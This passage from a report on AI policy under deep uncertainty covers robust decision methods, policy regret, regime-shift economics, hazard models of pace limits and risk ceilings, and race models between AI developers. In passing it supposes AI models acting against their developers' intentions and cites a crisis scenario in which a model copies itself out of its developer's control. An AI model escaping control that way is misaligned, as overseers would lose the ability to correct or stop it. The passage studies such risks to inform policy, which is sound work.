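The example makes several simplifying assumptions. Loss depends only on the years without defences, so delay helps only by giving defences time to catch up, and no danger remains once they are ready. The downside of the limit is the same however long it lasts, although a longer limit would postpone more of the benefits of AI. The planner also chooses only once, whereas a real planner could start with plan C and fund faster defences if a rival began to speed up, which might work better than any of the three plans.

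### Judging a plan by the date that actually came

People can make the same error in hindsight. Suppose a government adopts plan C, the limit works, and the capability arrives in year 4, just as the defences are ready. A reviewer might conclude that the government wasted 5 units, because plan A would also have been ready in year 4. But without the limit the capability would have arrived in year 2, and the government would have lost 40 units under plan A.

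Now suppose the limit starts a race and the capability arrives in year 1. Plan C loses 65. The reviewer assumes the capability would also have arrived in year 1 under plan B, which would then have lost 35, and concludes that choosing C added 30 to the loss. In fact, plan B would not have started a race. The capability would have arrived in year 2 and plan B would have lost 15, so choosing C added 50. Reviewers who use the observed date therefore underestimate both the harm done by a limit that backfires and the benefit of one that works.

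Machine learning researchers have studied a more general form of this problem. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) consider a player who chooses an action in each of many rounds, while an "adversary", meaning whatever environment the player faces, sets the loss. Standard regret compares the player's loss with the loss another action would have produced if the adversary had behaved the same way. Arora and colleagues point out that if the adversary reacts to earlier moves, this comparison describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary responds to the player's original moves even though the player made different ones. According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), standard regret "does not admit any natural interpretation" in such cases.

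An algorithm can even exploit the error. Suppose one action always makes the adversary impose the maximum loss in the next round, whatever the player then does. An algorithm that repeats this action does terribly, but its regret is close to zero because every alternative is assessed against the same adversary behaviour and looks equally bad.

Arora and colleagues propose to measure policy regret instead. For a player whose moves are $X_1, X_2, \ldots$ and alternatives that repeat one action $y$ for $T$ rounds, it is

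$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\ldots,X_t)\right] - \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\ldots,y),$$

where $f_t$ is the loss in round $t$, given everything the player has done so far. The second term is what would have happened if the player had used $y$ from the beginning and the adversary had reacted to that. The formula for regret with a moving date has the same structure, because each plan there meets the response it would itself have caused.

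Their results also show that no algorithm can learn the response by trial and error against an adversary with unlimited memory. The proof uses an adversary that looks only at the player's first move and, if it was the wrong one, imposes the maximum loss in every later round. The player cannot know in advance which move is wrong or repair the mistake afterward. If the adversary remembers only a fixed number of recent rounds, the player can learn by repeating each action until the effect of earlier actions wears off. Learning is slower in this case, and in a standard version of the problem regret grows as the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, compared with the square root for ordinary regret.

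Governments deciding on pace limits are closer to the hopeless case. They may get only one or two attempts before a dangerous capability arrives, and rivals' responses may outlast the limits. A country that builds data centres in response to a limit will still have them after the limit ends. Testing moderate limits now, as the AI Futures Project proposes, would provide some evidence about responses, but planners will have to estimate most of the response function from models, analogies and judgement.

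Later work treats the response function explicitly as unknown. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) describes an algorithm that keeps one set of plausible values for how the world works and another for how the opponent responds to the player's strategy, and narrows both as data come in. Mathematically, this is the same repair as adding $\rho$ to the list of uncertainties next to $b$. The proof that the algorithm works requires that a small change in the player's strategy cause only a small change in the response. A rival that ignored a mild pace limit and then began a crash programme when the limit became slightly stricter would break this condition.

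### When decisions change what is possible

Specialists in robust optimisation, a branch of applied mathematics, have another way to handle choices that affect the uncertainty. They define an uncertainty set, which contains every value they consider possible, and calculate the plan whose worst outcome over that set is best. RDM analysts instead test a list of plans that people have proposed. Most work in robust optimisation uses a set fixed in advance, but some uses a decision-dependent uncertainty set, which changes with the plan.

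The literature recognises two types of endogenous uncertainty. In type 1, a decision changes which values are possible or how likely they are. In type 2, a decision changes when a quantity comes into existence or when people find out its value. The standard example of type 2 is an oilfield, whose size nobody knows until a company drills. *A Unified Framework for Adjustable Robust Optimization with Endogenous Uncertainty* (Zhang and Feng, 2020) splits type 2 into 2a, where a decision determines whether an uncertain quantity exists, and 2b, where it determines whether anyone observes it. In its example of a company's product, the price affects demand (type 1), demand exists only if the company launches the product (2a), and a contract can determine when a customer has to order (2b).

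Each type has a counterpart in AI policy. A pace limit that moves the arrival date is type 1. How far rivals would comply with a treaty is type 2a, because the question arises only if governments sign one. A rule that made developers report how much of their research AI performs would be type 2b, because planners would learn sooner how fast AI is speeding up research. Zhang and Feng stress that such observation reduces uncertainty without altering the underlying quantity. But if developers change their behaviour because of the reporting rule, the rule is type 1 as well.

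*Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Nohadani and Sharma, 2016) uses a small invented road network to show why a fixed uncertainty set can be too cautious. A traveller wants the shortest route between two points, but any road may turn out longer than expected. In the worst case, one road is 50 per cent longer, or that 50 per cent is split among several roads. The route that looks shortest has a length of 95 but could reach 127, because most of it is one long road. A robust planner instead takes a route of many short roads, with an expected length of 97.4 and a worst case of 110.15.

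Nohadani and Sharma then let the planner reinforce one road, so that it can lengthen by at most 10 per cent. The best plan is to reinforce the long road and take a route that uses it, with an expected length of 95.3 and a worst case of 108.1. The improvement is small, about 2 per cent, but the planner finds it only because the uncertainty set shrinks with the decision. A fixed set would still contain a future in which the reinforced road was 50 per cent longer, so the planner would keep avoiding it. The first round of the three-plan example has the same flaw, because the planner protects against arrival in year 2 even under a limit that would have prevented it.

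A fixed set of possibilities can also understate a plan's worst regret. In the three-plan example, plan C's worst regret is 30 if the date cannot move and 50 if the limit can cause a race. Feng, Feng and Zhang (2020) note in *Multistage Robust Mixed-Integer Optimization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* that there may be no decision whose set of possibilities contains all the others. Planners therefore cannot always avoid this error by applying the riskiest decision's set to every plan.

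The drawback is that these problems are harder to solve. When the set is fixed and has flat sides, a robust version of a linear problem is about as easy to solve as an ordinary one. Nohadani and Sharma prove that it becomes NP-complete when the set depends on the decision, which means that no known method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. If the decisions that affect the set are all yes-or-no choices, standard software can handle the problem, although large cases may still be slow, so Feng and colleagues restrict their method to such choices. Plans with several stages, such as a limit that regulators adjust every year, are harder still. The usual approach uses a tree of possible histories, which according to Zhang and Feng grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities and the number of decisions that affect them, so they and others rely on approximations.

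The computation required hardly matters when an analyst is choosing between a few pace limits. With ten candidate plans, a thousand baseline dates and a hundred response functions, the analyst has to evaluate a formula like Gan's a million times, which a laptop can do quickly. Computation becomes an obstacle when the analyst wants a computer to search every possible schedule of compute floors, or when each evaluation requires a long simulation of several competing countries.

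### The response function is itself uncertain

A more serious problem is that these methods assume the planner knows how decisions affect the uncertainty. Nohadani and Sharma say that planners can learn this effect from data or from the context of an application. An engineer who reinforces a road can look at how earlier reinforced roads have performed, but no government has imposed a pace limit on the most advanced AI models and recorded the result.

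Luo and Mehrotra (2018), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets*, partly address this problem. In their framework, each decision has its own family of probability distributions, and the planner prepares for the worst one. They also describe a study by Hu and colleagues (2015) that treats the response function itself as unknown. A seller has to set a price without knowing how demand depends on it. Hu and colleagues use past sales to build a family of plausible demand curves, then choose the price with the best worst-case result.

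Unlike an AI planner, their seller has sales records, and everyone agrees that demand falls as the price rises, so every curve in the family slopes the same way. With a pace limit, experts disagree about the direction of the effect as well as its size. If analysts allowed every conceivable response function, they could find one that ruined any plan meant to change the date. Only plans such as B, whose loss is 15 in every row of the table, would survive, whether or not pace limits work.

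Analysts therefore have to restrict the family and should say how they did so. They can use models of AI development to rule out some responses. In Gan's illustrative calibration, a developer that puts nearly all its computing power into research gains only about three months. For a race to bring arrival forward by a full year, developers would need more chips or some other change beyond reallocating the ones they have. If three months were the limit, C's worst regret would fall from 50 to 35, still more than twice B's.

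Analysts should also avoid averaging experts' response functions. If one expert predicts a two-year delay and another predicts a race that brings arrival forward by a year, the average is a six-month delay, which neither expects. An analyst who tested plan C only against the average would learn nothing about this disagreement. RDM analysts can keep each expert's function as a separate set of futures and check whether any plan does acceptably in all of them.

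A plan can also narrow the range of responses, as the traveller did by reinforcing a road. A common rule that binds all competing developers equally is an attempt to do this. In the three-plan example, if an agreement with rivals ruled out the race, the limit could be up to 5 units worse than it is now and plan C would still match or beat plan B on worst regret. Planners can use this comparison to estimate what such an agreement would be worth, but not how often one would prevent a race.

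The question is now whether this limit would delay the capability by at least nine months and whether it could make things worse, rather than when the capability will arrive. The uncertainty is just as deep, but the answer bears directly on the choice.

### Who can take the date as given

Many planners can leave out the response function and lose nothing, because their choices cannot move the arrival date by more than a few days. In the three-plan example, moving the date by a fraction of a year changes a plan's loss by at most 20 times that fraction. A one-day shift therefore changes the loss by at most about 0.05 units, while the gaps between plans are 5 units or more.

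A hospital deciding whether to stock protective equipment or train staff to recognise an engineered pathogen is in this position, as is a city preparing its water system for AI-assisted cyberattacks. Both can treat the arrival date as an exogenous uncertainty and follow the ordinary steps of RDM, but they still don't know the date and still need to account for policy. A hospital doesn't control whether the United States adopts a pace limit, but the decision affects it, so the range of dates it tests should be wide enough to include futures with and without a limit.

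Most small states can do the same, though size is an imperfect guide. Dutch export policy, for example, could affect the growth of computing power because a Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that leading chip manufacturers rely on for their most advanced chips. Small actors can also affect the date by acting together. If one town refuses a data centre, it will probably be built elsewhere, but if many towns refuse at once, construction could slow. A town can therefore reasonably treat the date as exogenous in its emergency plan and as endogenous when it joins a national campaign against data centres.

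The American and Chinese governments, the leading AI developers and their chip suppliers, and any group of countries negotiating a treaty cannot take the arrival date as given, even if they have no wish to change it. Doing nothing is also a plan with its own arrival date, and the baseline date depends partly on what they are already doing.

### How proposals to use these methods for AI treat arrival

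Researchers began proposing RDM and related methods for AI policy before anyone had settled how to treat the arrival date. Most proposals deal with preparing for AI or responding to a crisis, and they assume the planner cannot control the date.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) proposes a way for governments to decide which emergency capabilities they need, meaning their own capabilities rather than those of AI. The American and British governments already maintain lists of such capabilities for other disasters. Governments would build a broad set of AI crisis scenarios and work out which capabilities each would require. Since no government could afford them all, they would favour those that are useful in many futures and those that give cheap protection against the worst ones. They would repeat the exercise whenever a signpost reached an agreed level, and the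 paper suggests RDM as one method for doing so. Crisis capabilities probably have little effect on when the crisis comes, so a fixed set of scenarios is reasonable for choosing among them, but not for deciding whether to impose a pace limit, which could change that date.

*Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) concerns governments as users of AI. It argues that good governance cannot depend on one forecast of technological progress to 2030, and it recommends controls that officials tighten or relax as they learn more. A ministry deciding how to use AI in its own offices is in much the same position as the hospital, so it can assume that its choices don't affect the pace of progress, but the government it belongs to may not be able to.

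Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing disasters and neglect what happens when prevention fails. He recommends RDM and proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would publish a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan listing what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. Companies with better plans might receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Some might have to post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

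Mengesha's scenarios are crises, such as a cyberattack that disables biosafety systems in laboratories or a model that copies itself out of its developer's control. He does not ask how a policy would change when such crises become possible. The registry could help answer that question if the library also included the adoption of a pace limit. Rivals would then have to state in advance whether they would slow down, carry on or speed up, which would provide evidence about the response function. But companies that opposed a limit would have a reason to threaten a race, and they would lose little by doing so. Bonds would help only if a company also lost money when it said it would speed up and then didn't, and it is hard to imagine a regulator enforcing that.

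Sarma and colleagues treat the arrival of dangerous capabilities mainly as something to forecast. They recommend investments that are worthwhile in every scenario, such as technical expertise and monitoring capacity for governments, and safety and evaluation systems that grow with capability for developers. They would introduce policies in response to events, with security measures following demonstrations of capability and economic adjustment following visible economic change. These recommendations do not require knowing the arrival date, but they give no method for choosing between preparing for a date and trying to change it. The conditional forecasts they call for would provide some of the information needed for that choice.

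*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also published by RAND, is the clearest example of a plan that deliberately leaves the date alone. Frelinger and Mueller advise the United States to avoid strategic disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), whatever course AGI takes, and to keep as many long-term options open as possible, without trying to win the race to AGI or restrict the pace of progress towards it. The United States has more influence over the date than almost any other actor, so its government would be choosing this plan over others that change the date, and could not justify that choice by claiming that the date is exogenous.

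The three-plan example gives a reason to make that choice. Plan B, a simple version of riding out, is the best plan whenever the possible futures include a race, because it works equally well whatever the response function is. But it is available only if someone can get the defences ready by year 2. Sarma and colleagues warn that, if human-level AI arrives as early as some developers' leaders predict, many of the preparations they describe may not be ready in time. Without plan B, the planner has to choose between A and C. Across the same futures, including the race, plan A's worst regret is 35 and plan C's is 25, so plan C, the pace limit, is the better choice even though it might backfire.

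## When delay lowers the danger and when it only prolongs it

In the three-plan example, delay helped because someone was building defences in the meantime. If nobody is making the technology safer, a pace limit may only prolong people's exposure to it. Environmental economists have studied such problems since the 1970s, for fisheries that may collapse and lakes that may suddenly turn foul. They distinguish hazards that a planner cannot influence from hazards that a planner makes more or less likely, and the best policy for one kind can be the opposite of the best policy for the other.

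### Fishing under the threat of collapse

A manager decides how many fish to leave in the sea. Catching a fish earns money now but leaves fewer to breed. Let $G(s)$ be the yearly growth of a stock of size $s$, and let $r$ be the discount rate, the yearly rate at which the manager marks down future income. With no threat of disaster, the manager lets the stock settle at the size where one more fish would add $r$ fish to yearly growth, so that $G'(s) = r$.

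Polasky, de Zeeuw and Wagener (2010), in *Optimal Management with Potential Regime Shifts*, add the threat of a regime shift, an abrupt and lasting change in the system. Its hazard rate, $\lambda$, is here the chance per year that the shift happens, given that it has not happened yet. Their equations imply that the best stock before the shift satisfies

$$G'(s) = r + \lambda(s)\left[1 - \frac{V_2'(s)}{p}\right] + \lambda'(s)\,\frac{V_1(s) - V_2(s)}{p},$$

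where $p$ is the price of a fish, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the values of the fishery before and after the shift. Growth flattens as the stock rises, so a larger right side means that the manager keeps fewer fish.

The middle term is the expected loss on the fish still in the sea when the shift comes. If the shift kills them all, an extra fish is worth nothing afterwards, so the term equals the hazard rate $\lambda$ and the manager fishes harder, as if the discount rate had risen by $\lambda$. If the shift only slows the growth of the stock, the surviving fish still fetch the same price, so the term is zero. The last term favours a larger stock when more fish make the shift less likely, and is zero when the hazard is exogenous.

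The table applies the formula to a fish stock that grows by $s(1-s)$ a year, where $s$ is the stock as a share of the largest stock the sea can support. The 5 per cent discount rate, the 10 per cent hazard rate at the chosen stock and the effects of extra fish are invented, so the results are illustrative.

| What the shift does | What an extra tenth of stock does to the hazard rate | Stock the manager keeps |
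|---|---|---|
| No shift is possible | – | 0.475 |
| Kills the stock | Nothing | 0.425 |
| Kills the stock | Lowers it by half a percentage point | 0.466 |
| Kills the stock | Lowers it by one percentage point | 0.508 |
| Cuts the most the sea can support by a quarter | Nothing | 0.475 |
| Cuts the most the sea can support by a quarter | Lowers it by one percentage point | 0.494 |

A collapse risk that the manager can't change makes the best policy more aggressive, while a slowdown risk that the manager can't change has no effect on it. If the manager can make a slowdown less likely, the best policy is always more cautious. If the manager can make a collapse less likely, the best policy could be more aggressive or more cautious, because the extra discounting favors aggression and the chance to lower the hazard favors caution. In the table, the best policy becomes more cautious once an extra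 tenth of stock lowers the hazard rate by about 0.6 percentage points.

Polasky and colleagues report an ambiguous result for William Reed's 1988 work on fisheries and Clarke and Reed's 1994 work on pollution because both concern collapses that the planner can influence. De Zeeuw and Zemel (2012) find the same pattern for emissions in *Regime Shifts and Uncertainty in Pollution Control*. When the shift is a "doomsday" that destroys all value, a constant hazard rate leads the planner to pollute more, while a hazard rate that rises with pollution can lead the planner to pollute more or less. When the shift only makes pollution more harmful, the planner pollutes less, because pollution already in the lake will do more damage afterwards. If the hazard rate depends strongly on pollution, the planner may even emit less before the shift than after it.

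These results also depend on how much the planner minds uneven income. Polasky and colleagues assume that a manager can sell any surplus at once at an unchanged price, an assumption Ren and Polasky relaxed in 2014. According to To's *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2026), they found that a planner who does not much mind large swings in the harvest may respond to a possible slowdown in fish growth by fishing harder. A likely reason is that slower growth would make fish left in the sea a poorer investment, while a planner who dislikes swings would still want a reserve to soften the fall. More uncertainty can also justify less caution. In work by Brozović and Schlenker that Polasky and colleagues cite, caution rises with the size of random shocks and then falls, because very large shocks will push the system past its threshold whatever the planner does.

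A permanent loss of human control over AI would be a collapse in this sense, so these models give no general reason to expect caution to be best. Someone who thinks the catastrophe is equally likely whatever anyone does has a reason to enjoy the benefits of AI sooner, while someone who thinks restraint lowers the hazard steeply has a reason to wait. Slowing AI development can also raise or lower the total hazard, whereas leaving more fish in the sea never makes the fishery's collapse more likely.

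### Danger per month and danger per step

To work out which, Gan uses a distinction that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014. State hazard is danger that accrues per month of having a model of a given capability, because each month of use gives the model more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard is danger that accrues per unit of capability gained, because each advance means training a model whose properties nobody knows yet. At capability $F$, the hazard rate per month is

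$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}.$$

Here $h$ is state hazard, $k$ is step hazard, $\dot F$ is the pace of progress, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge, such as methods for testing models or making them pursue the goals their developers intend. Adding about 0.69 to $S$ halves both kinds of hazard. The probability of catastrophe is $1 - e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the total hazard accumulated over time.

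Suppose a developer makes an advance with a step hazard of 0.05 while state hazard is 0.01 a month, and safety research achieves nothing. If the advance takes six months, the cumulative hazard is 0.11. If it takes twelve, the total rises to 0.17, because the step hazard is still 0.05 and the extra six months of exposure add 0.06.

Two people can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is but disagree about a pace limit, if one thinks the danger lies mainly in steps and the other thinks it lies mainly in states. Without safety learning, the first would expect the limit to make no difference to the total danger, and the second would expect it to do harm. Both could support a limit if people used the time to learn how to make later models safer.

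### What a month of delay is worth

Gan defines the value of a month as the cumulative hazard removed by one more month of delay. If $T$ is the arrival date, then

$$V = -\frac{dH}{dT}.$$

In the simplest case, the state hazard $h$ is constant and there is no step hazard or safety learning. The cumulative hazard is then $hT$, and each month of delay adds $h$ to it, so $V = -h$. If $h$ is 0.01 a month, a year's delay adds 0.12.

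Safety learning alone does not make the value of a month of delay positive. Suppose safety knowledge grows at a steady rate $\sigma$, while state hazard before protection is still the same at every capability. The cumulative hazard becomes $\int_0^T h e^{-\sigma t}\,dt$, and the value of a month of delay is $-he^{-\sigma T}$, which is closer to zero but still negative. A fast developer and a slow one face the same danger in every month when both are working, and the slow one then faces some extra months. Delay lowers the danger only if it lets knowledge build up before the developer reaches a more dangerous model or takes a risky step.

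In Gan's illustrative calibration, three quarters of the cumulative hazard at full speed comes in the last three of the 18 months, and half of the total is state hazard. Safety research at its usual 5 per cent of computing power removes 8.3 per cent of all later hazard each month. At full speed, a month of delay removes about 0.108 of cumulative hazard by allowing more learning and adds about 0.026 through longer exposure, a net reduction of 0.083 after rounding. If the same total danger were compressed into nine months, the hazard added by longer exposure would rise to 0.064, and a month of delay would be worth barely half as much. People who expect very sudden progress therefore cannot assume that delay is worth more because there is less time.

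The timing of a pause matters too. A month's pause adds the state hazard of the model the developer already has, but it lowers all the hazard still to come. At the model's initial capability, the added exposure is tiny and nearly all the danger lies ahead. In Gan's scenario, a month's pause at the start removes 0.117 of cumulative hazard if safety research continues as usual, and 0.255 if the developer moves its capability research budget into safety. By month 16, a pause with the usual safety research adds more danger than it removes, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little hazard left to prevent.

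This conflicts with the AI Futures Project's view that extra time is more valuable when models are more capable. The disagreement depends on whether researchers learn faster by studying stronger models and whether what they learn from weak models still works on strong ones, and nobody has established either. Gan tests both with a twelve-month pause that moves the research budget into safety. If early knowledge keeps its full value, it is best to start the pause at once, even if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. If productivity triples but half the early knowledge is lost, the best start is month nine. Waiting helps only slightly, though, leaving a 27 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 30.

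If safety research produces nothing, whether a limit on the pace of development does harm depends on its form. In Gan's scenario, compute floors that stretch development from 18 months to 30 raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on the models used for research raises it by 16.8, because both lengthen the time spent with dangerous models. A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the probability by 4.7 points. The developer waits while its model is fairly harmless and resumes with more computing power, so it passes through the dangerous levels faster. A pause of the same length raises the probability if it starts in about month 13 or later.

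The benefit of that early pause depends on step hazard rising in strict proportion to speed. If rushing through the last stages is disproportionately dangerous, because testers have no time to examine each new model, the catch-up after the pause could add more hazard than the pause removed. Critics of pauses call this problem an overhang, in which unused computing power builds up and makes progress jump when the pause ends.

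### A ceiling on danger and a deadline on delay

Gan's paper on risk ceilings, in its November 2026 version, uses this model to work out a robust method in which the plan changes both the hazard and the arrival date. A regulator promises a ceiling on the industry's total hazard rate of 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent a month for each of three companies, which is close to the risk cap that the AI Futures Project proposes. The regulator also promises a deadline: no level of capability may arrive more than twelve months later than it would have at full speed. Twelve months is roughly how long the AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need to catch up if the leader halted.

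The regulator has to choose a rule without knowing how productive safety research is. Gan measures this productivity relative to the fitted value of 8.3 per cent a month, so a productivity of 0.5 means that the same research produces half as much knowledge. A promise counts as a guarantee only if it holds at every productivity the regulator cannot rule out. As in robust optimisation, the plan has to work in the worst case, but here only one quantity is uncertain.

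The final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month with no safety knowledge. That is a rate, not a probability, and it would leave about a 6 per cent chance of getting through a single month. It is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. Putting all computing power into safety research, twenty times the usual share, makes learning only 2.74 times as fast, because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns. At the fitted productivity, each halving then takes 2.9 months and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2. Development may last at most 30 months, which is 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows. The lowest productivity at which both promises could hold is therefore

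$$\frac{17.2}{30} \approx 0.57.$$

Slowing, pausing or reordering the work cannot avoid this limit, because the developer has to produce the knowledge before the final model exists. Meeting the limit does not guarantee success, because the calculation assumes the developer spends all its computing power on safety for the full 30 months, leaving none for developing the model.

The policy Gan proposes comes close to the limit. The developer first puts all its computing power into safety research for twelve months, during which its models do not improve. It then follows the full-speed development path a year late, using one eighth of its computing power, which has grown by then, and puts the rest into safety research. Gan shows that this keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. The requirement exceeds 0.57 mainly because the developer also has to offset the step hazard of the last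 advance, which is as large as the state hazard and adds one more halving.

At the fitted productivity, learning first and then replaying development leaves a 2 per cent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. At a productivity of 0.69, the same policy leaves 8 per cent. Full speed carries more than 75 per cent at that productivity, so comparing 8 per cent with 75 per cent if anything understates the benefit.

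Under this plan, customers get no AI services until month 30. Gan estimates that they lose 13 per cent of the value of five years of services, and all of the value of the first two. The five-year loss is low because computing power doubles every six months, so most of the value comes in the last two and a half years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the fitted value, a plan with smaller losses for customers would suffice. The developer would learn for 7.5 months, then give 21 per cent of its computing power to capability research, 40 per cent to safety and 39 per cent to customers. Customers would lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value but still about half of the two-year value, and the remaining risk would be 8 per cent.

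| Lowest productivity the regulator cannot rule out | Can it promise both the ceiling and the deadline? | Loss of five-year services |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No, under any rule | – |
| Between 0.57 and 0.69 | Unknown | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, by learning for 12 months and then replaying | 13 per cent |
| 1 (the fitted value) | Yes, by learning for 7.5 months and then replaying | 4.1 per cent |

Better evidence about safety research is valuable here even if it does not change anyone's forecast of when dangerous capabilities will arrive. It can make it possible to keep a promise that was impossible to keep before, and it makes a promise that was already possible easier to keep.

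The order of work matters as much as the ceiling. Gan also simulates a developer that continues at full speed until it reaches the same ceiling, then slows just enough to stay beneath it and moves the spare research budget into safety. At the fitted productivity, this developer also finishes twelve months late, but the probability of catastrophe is 64.5 per cent because the risk accumulates over the many months it spends at the ceiling. A monthly hazard rate of 0.0492 held for 30 months would give a probability of about 77 per cent, so a monthly cap of this size does not by itself ensure safety.

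A ceiling can prolong the danger if safety research is weaker than the regulator hoped. At half the fitted productivity, a developer that slows down at the ceiling finishes 25 months late instead of 12, and the probability of catastrophe is 6.6 percentage points higher than at full speed. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it finishes 52 months late and the probability is 20 points higher than at full speed. Gan holds the full-speed probability at 75 per cent in these results, which implies that the models are less dangerous when research is weaker. If the models are instead as dangerous as in the fitted case, the full-speed probability at half productivity rises to 93.5 per cent. The ceiling then lowers it to 88.1 per cent, but with a delay of 33 months, so the deadline fails in this case too.

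Under rules that fix the use of computing power, such as floors, the dates stay the same at any productivity, but the risk varies. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, with the full-speed probability held at 75 per cent, floors lower the risk by 15 points and a twelve-month pause with extra safety research lowers it by 20. A regulator who cannot rule out such low productivity learns from Gan's guarantee only that the two promises cannot both be kept. To find the least bad plan, the regulator would have to compare the regret of floors, pauses and ceilings at each productivity, as in RDM.

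### What the guarantee rests on

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan derived the fitted value from the AI Futures Project's judgement that its risk cap would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. He assumed that the cap would have the same effect as a twelve-month pause at the start, with computing power held constant. The figures of 0.57 and 0.69 are therefore multiples of a value based on opinion, and a regulator has no experiment that would show whether the true productivity is 0.4 or 1.4.

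The form of the equation also matters. In Gan's model, the sixth halving of the hazard is as easy as the first. If researchers solve the easy problems first, the later halvings would take longer and 17.2 months would be too short. Learning first also works only if lessons from the initial model make later models safer. If half of that knowledge is lost by the end, the policy needs a productivity of about 1.07, which is above the fitted value, so it would fail.

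The other main inputs are also the AI Futures Project's judgements, including the 18-month slower stretch and the 75 per cent probability at full speed. Many people would put the danger lower, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent for outcomes of this kind. Gan finds that the required productivities of 0.57 and 0.69 do not change if the full-speed probability is lower, but only because he tightens the ceiling in proportion. If the probability were 25 per cent and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 a month, the same arithmetic would lower the 0.57 to about 0.35. The choice of ceiling thus depends on how dangerous the regulator thinks AI is, which experts dispute. Lengthening the slower stretch to 36 months lowers the required productivities slightly, to 0.50 and 0.59, but raises the loss of five-year services from 13 to 43 per cent.

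The policy also relies on computing power growing 32-fold over 30 months while the developer earns nothing from customers. A government might pay for this, as might investors who trusted the plan, but a developer that depends on revenue could not. If computing power grew more slowly, the replay would take a larger share of it and leave less for safety research. The result also depends on how much safety research advances capabilities. In a variant where a fifth of safety computing power advances capabilities, slowing down at the ceiling raises the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points, whereas in the main scenario it lowers the probability by 10.5.

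Gan's model assumes that a rival would need twelve months to catch up, whatever the leader does. Yet learning first requires the leading developer to stop improving its models for a year, which a rival could probably see and might treat as an opportunity. If the rival invested more and needed only six months to catch up, development could last at most 24 months. Gan's formulas would then put the minimum productivity at 0.72, and the requirement for learning first and then replaying at about 0.91. A regulator who had adopted the policy because a productivity of 0.69 seemed safe to assume would no longer have the guarantee.

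## How rivals respond when one developer or country slows

One developer slowing down delays a dangerous capability only if the others also slow down or were already behind. Economists and game theorists have tried to predict rivals' reactions from what each stands to gain. Their models reach different conclusions and use illustrative numbers, but they help identify what determines those reactions.

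### Cutting corners to stay ahead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model of a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety, $s$, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is enmity, so at $e=1$ a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

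A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. The table applies the formulas with $\mu = 2$, so skill can change a team's score by twice as much as recklessness can. It gives the probability of disaster, in per cent, when each team has chosen the level of safety that serves it best given what the others do.

| What the teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity ½ | Five teams, enmity 1 |
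|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Only their own capability | 33 | 19 | 67 |
| Everyone's capability | 42 | 23 | 67 |

More information about teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. When every team can see every capability, the leader takes only the precautions that its lead allows, and a leader with a close rival takes almost none. A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has to act on its average chance of winning, and often finds that recklessness isn't worthwhile. But if skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own.

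Under adaptive pathways, someone has to measure how capable developers' models are before a trigger can fire. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, publishing those measurements could make a close race worse, which is a reason for officials to collect them in confidence. But Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs.

### What a month's head start is worth

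Armstrong and colleagues model how careful teams are, but not when they finish. Gan's race model adds the dates. Three developers each choose a constant research share and keep 5 per cent of their computing power for safety. Developer $n$ chooses its share to maximise

$$U_n = e^{-H}\,e^{-rT_n}\,(\Pi\,p_n + B).$$

$H$ is the cumulative hazard from all three developers, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys everyone's stake, so $e^{-H}$ is the probability that the stakes survive. $T_n$ is the developer's arrival date, and $r$ is a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month. $B$ is the value of a surviving developer regardless of who leads the market, and $\Pi$ is a commercial prize worth three times $B$, which the developer wins with probability $p_n$. A one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against each rival by 2.5, so a developer that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive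 together wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together.

Gan then calculates a hurdle, the smallest cut in cumulative hazard that makes one more month of delay worthwhile. A racing developer that delays by a month loses 2.75 per cent of its payoff, 0.25 per cent from discounting and 2.5 per cent from worse odds in the race. If it slows down alone, the danger from its own models falls and all three developers benefit equally. It bears the whole loss but gets only a third of the benefit, so the total benefit has to be three times the loss, or about 8.3 per cent.

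Under a common rule the hurdle is only 0.25 per cent, because all three developers slow together, share the whole benefit, and keep the same odds of winning the prize. If they chose separately but the prize did not depend on speed, the hurdle would be three times as high, at 0.75 per cent.

Each developer slows until the value of a month of delay falls to its hurdle. The table gives the results, all published by Gan except the 37 months, which follows from his arrival formula.

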